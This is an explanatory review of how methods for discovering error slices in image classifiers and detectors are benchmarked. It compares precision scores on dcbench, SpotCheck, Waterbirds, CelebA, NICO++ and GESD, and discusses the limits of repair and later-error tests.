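A good score on a correlation slice doesn't show that a method can separate the factor behind the slice from other causes of error. On correlation slices in photographs, Domino was beaten by a simple baseline that groups images by their true label and the model's answer, without looking at the images, and returns each group as a slice. If the stop-sign detector has learned that snow means no sign, most of the signs it misses will be snowy. When seven in ten of them are, ten missed signs picked at random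 will score 0.7 on average, even though nothing has separated snow from the other causes of missed signs.

### Four methods on the same cases

Eyuboglu and colleagues released many of their cases as a benchmark called dcbench. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) describes how others use it to test a new method, by having the method divide the data into groups and comparing those groups with the planted slices. According to dcbench's *Tasks* documentation page, each case includes the trained model, its predictions and activations, CLIP embeddings of the images, and the slice labels for the test set.

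Yu and colleagues ran their method, MCSD, and three earlier ones on the 886 public cases. Of these, 520 are correlation slices in celebrity portraits. The rest, 118 rare slices and 248 noisy-label slices, come from ImageNet, so the public cases include no medical data. The table gives precision at 10.

| Method | Correlation | Rare | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
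| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

MCSD leads in every column by about 9 to 11 points. It did worst on correlation slices. The comparison leaves out the simple baseline that had beaten Domino on those slices, so it is unclear whether MCSD would beat that baseline.

The top ten images are also the easiest part of a slice to get right. Average precision also takes into account the images ranked below them, and on noisy-label slices it was only 38.4% for MCSD and 31.3% for Domino. An engineer who wants to measure the error rate on a whole group, or collect every image in it for a repair, needs the rest of the ranking to be right too.

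Yu and colleagues also found a fault in the answer key. Many cases contain more than one planted slice, and the model did better on a number of these slices than it did overall. They therefore scored each case only on the slice where the model did worst. Planting a cause of failure evidently doesn't guarantee a failure, so benchmark designers need to check that the model actually does worse on each planted slice.

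PlaneSpot ranks last here, but Plumb and colleagues, who designed it, found in their own tests that it was competitive with earlier methods and often better. One possible reason is that PlaneSpot normally uses the classifier's own embeddings, whereas Yu and colleagues used CLIP embeddings in their main experiments. Each team's method did well in its own comparison, so a single benchmark's ranking is weak evidence about which method to use.

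### When every weakness is known

Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, a set of artificial tests, to measure what precision at 10 leaves out. A program draws simple images of squares, circles, rectangles and text, varying properties such as size, colour and texture. A classifier then learns to detect squares. To create a blind spot, such as images with both a square and a blue circle, the program gives every training image of that kind the wrong label. In the 100 main tests, each model had one to three blind spots, each defined by five to seven properties. The models were about 99% accurate outside the blind spots and almost always wrong inside them, so there could be few weaknesses that nobody had planted.

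With a complete answer key, it is possible to count both misses and false alarms. A discovered slice belongs to a blind spot if a large enough share of its images lie inside it. A method has found a blind spot if the slices that belong to it together cover enough of its images. The two scores are

discovery rate = blind spots found / all blind spots

false discovery rate = slices that belong to no blind spot / all slices returned

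Suppose a model has three blind spots and a method returns ten slices. Six of the slices belong to blind spots and together cover two of the three. The discovery rate is then 67% and the false discovery rate 40%. (Plumb and colleagues leave out cases with a discovery rate of zero when they compute false discovery rates, so that figure describes a method only where it found something.)

Several slices can together count as finding one blind spot. If a method returns "zebras with people" and "zebras without people", a user can combine them and conclude that the model fails on zebras. But this rule doesn't help when a method merges two blind spots into one slice. If 80% of a slice's images must come from the same blind spot to count as a match, a slice that is half snow and half fog matches neither, though an engineer might find "bad weather" a useful answer.

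Getting a complete answer key meant using drawings and groups of images that the model almost always gets wrong. The snowy stop signs, which the detector gets right 60% of the time, would be much harder to find. Plumb and colleagues report that their main trends also held in tests on photographs, where they had less control.

### Biases that everyone has read about

Another common test is whether a method rediscovers a known bias. The Waterbirds dataset has birds cut from photographs and pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and models tend to fail on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, blond hair is correlated with being female. NICO++ has photographs of six categories, such as mammals and waterways, in six contexts, such as grass and dim light. Testers select the training images so that category and context match in 75%, 90% or 95%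 of them.

*GH-ESD* gives precision at 10 for several methods on these datasets.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ (95% match) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-to-Text | 0.92 | 0.64 | not given |
| Domino | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| LADDER | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| FACTS | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| GH-ESD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Three of these five methods have a perfect score on Waterbirds, so it can no longer separate the best methods. Domino's score falls from 1.00 on Waterbirds to 0.27 on NICO++, so a perfect score on one known bias is weak evidence of how well a method will do on another dataset.

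Most figures for the other methods come from their original papers rather than from a new run on the same classifier. A difference of a few points may therefore be due to the set-up, not the methods.

These biases also differ from the weaknesses that an engineer most needs to find. They are few and strong, and each can be named in a word or two. Researchers have written about them for years, so a language model that proposes hypotheses may have been trained on text that names them.

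In the tests of GH-ESD, the prompts revealed even more. For Waterbirds, the task description given to the language model stated that the birds had been cut out and placed on different backgrounds. For NICO++, it listed all six contexts. An engineer might know such things about their own data, so this isn't necessarily unfair, but the test then measures how well the method matches images to a known factor, not whether it can discover one. Replacing the language model with either of two others changed the NICO++ score by at most 0.02. The researchers take this as a sign of robustness, but the change would probably also be small if the prompt contained most of the answer.

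Fresh failures planted in unpublished images would be a better test of discovery, as long as nobody describes the planted factor in the prompt.

### Failures that experts found

GESD, the dataset released with GH-ESD, is built from real model errors. Four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, processed about 12,000 images of everyday scenes, roads and faces. Three senior researchers studied the errors and agreed on 42 failure descriptions, 21 for detection and 21 for segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours deciding which objects matched each description and correcting their outlines.

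One of the descriptions is of a red traffic sign that a detector mistakes for a stop sign. Others are of objects partly blocked by people or in unusual places. These failures are closer to what an engineer would encounter than failures on birds pasted onto the wrong background.

On the detection half, precision at 10 was 0.73 for GH-ESD, 0.63 for HiBug2, 0.31 for an adapted version of the older HiBug and 0.28 for an adapted FACTS. The adapted FACTS was seriously handicapped because it treated a whole image as wrong if the detector made a mistake on any object in it. GH-ESD's lead over HiBug2 is more convincing, because HiBug2 returned 3,666 slices to GH-ESD's 102, so any advantage from having more chances to match would have gone to HiBug2. On the segmentation half, GH-ESD scored 0.81, but it scored zero on surfboards that the model missed on land.

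The researchers chose precision because recall depends heavily on the rule for matching discovered slices to expert ones. People can describe the same failure at different levels of detail, so one expert slice may correspond to several discovered ones, or the reverse. If the experts list "snow" and a method returns "snow on the sign" and "falling snow", the method found nothing under a strict matching rule and everything under a loose one.

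Elsewhere, the paper reports a kind of recall, using a language model to judge whether descriptions match. GH-ESD found 90% of the 21 expert slices (about 19), and HiBug2 found 71% (about 15). But this recall is measured against the experts' list, which contains only what three people noticed.

The final step in building GESD replaces the model's prediction with the correct answer for every object outside the expert slices. This hides failures that went unnoticed, so they can't confuse the scores, but it also removes the scattered mistakes that make real slices hard to see. A method that does well on GESD may do worse on the raw output of the same detectors.

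### Scores that need no answer key

Yu and colleagues also compared methods on failures that nobody had planted, judging each slice by the model's accuracy on it and by how coherent it was. For blond people in CelebA, the model was right 76.4% of the time overall, 33.8% on MCSD's slice and 26.3% on Spotlight's. Spotlight found the worse failure, but MCSD's slice was more coherent, with a manifold compactness (links between near neighbours, per image) of 8.09 against 5.71. They prefer coherence because people have to interpret the result.

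However, MCSD searches for slices with high compactness, so it has a built-in advantage on this measure. On dcbench, compactness and precision ranked the four methods in the same order, except that Domino and Spotlight swapped places on correlation slices. This is some support for the measure, but four methods are too few to validate it.

The results on driving scenes are easier to judge by eye. In the samples that Yu and colleagues show, MCSD's pedestrian and traffic-light slices both consist of night scenes. The detector's average precision, a standard detection score, was 53.8% for pedestrians in the slice and 71.4% for pedestrians overall. Night is a plausible cause, but *What Is Wrong with My Model?* warns that a model that fails on a discovered slice often does not fail on the complete group that the slice seems to represent.

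Comparing slices with people's judgments tests whether a slice makes sense to someone, which coherence in an embedding can't guarantee. But in the user study by Johnson and colleagues, different participants formed different hypotheses about the same slice. The three GESD experts agreed on a single list, so their benchmark can't show how much their lists would have differed if each had written one alone.

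The same user study is one of the few comparisons that checked people's conclusions about natural failures against additional images. Domino did better than PlaneSpot in that study, as it did on dcbench. Gao and colleagues did a similar check when they compared their interactive search with Domino on new images. Both studies can show whether a reported weakness is real, but not what share of the weaknesses a method found.

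### Whether the repair works

If a discovered slice is useful, training on more images like those in it should help. Yu and colleagues tested this by adding images that fit MCSD's slices to the training data, then comparing the result with that of adding the same number of random images. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, with groups defined by known attributes.

| Dataset | Original model | Random images added | Guided images added |
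|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity portraits | 37.8% | 42.4% | 59.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 40.3% | 50.0% | 70.1% |

Because of the control, this is good evidence that the slices pointed to useful data. Average accuracy on the portraits hardly changed (95.3% with random images and 95.4% with guided ones), so the average alone would not have shown the benefit. Similarly, testing on known groups can't show a gain or loss on a group that nobody labelled.

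Repair scores don't always follow discovery scores. On CelebA, Domino and FACTS both had a discovery precision of 0.90, but repairing the model with their slices gave a worst-group accuracy of 82.7% for Domino and only 60.0% for FACTS. On Waterbirds, the repaired models for four methods scored between 88.9% and 90.4%, a range no larger than the usual variation between training runs. These figures come from *GH-ESD*, which used a different repair procedure for LADDER than for the other three methods, so even a clear difference between LADDER and the others could come from the repair procedure.

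In a related experiment on bicycles, ordinary extra training raised the detector's average precision from 27.2 to 28.6, while training that gave more weight to bicycles partly hidden by people raised it to 33.6. But the second run also used a learning rate five times as high, so the extra weight may explain only part of the gain.

Another complication is that fixing one slice may also help related ones. *HiBug2* repaired a classifier that failed on white, sitting teddy bears, then tested it on those bears, on images that shared one of the two properties, and on images that shared neither. An improvement limited to the chosen slice supports the slice's description better than an improvement everywhere. Even then, the images added for the repair may have helped through some other property that they share.

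### Predicting later mistakes

A more direct test would be to record the slices now and measure how well they predict, unchanged, the model's mistakes on images collected later. Splitting one dataset in two, as dcbench does, only partly achieves this, because both halves come from the same distribution. Images from another month or another town would show whether a weakness persists when other conditions change.

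This test can't measure the share of factors found either, but it can measure the share of errors that occur on photographs without the known factors. Suppose the stop-sign detector makes 500 mistakes on its next 10,000 photographs, which resemble the earlier ones. Of those mistakes, 395 are on the 800 photographs that show dusk or snow. The other 105, or 21% of the mistakes, are spread over the remaining 9,200 photographs, an error rate of 1.1%. Any factors the engineer has missed can account for at most 105 errors on photographs without dusk or snow.

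That limit is useful, but a missed factor could also cause some of the 395 errors, for example if a dirty lens does harm only at dusk. The limit also applies only to the conditions in the new photographs, so a factor that was rare in them could cause many more errors elsewhere. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools such as Domino could give people a false sense of security, and advise them to keep testing on representative, accurately labelled images.
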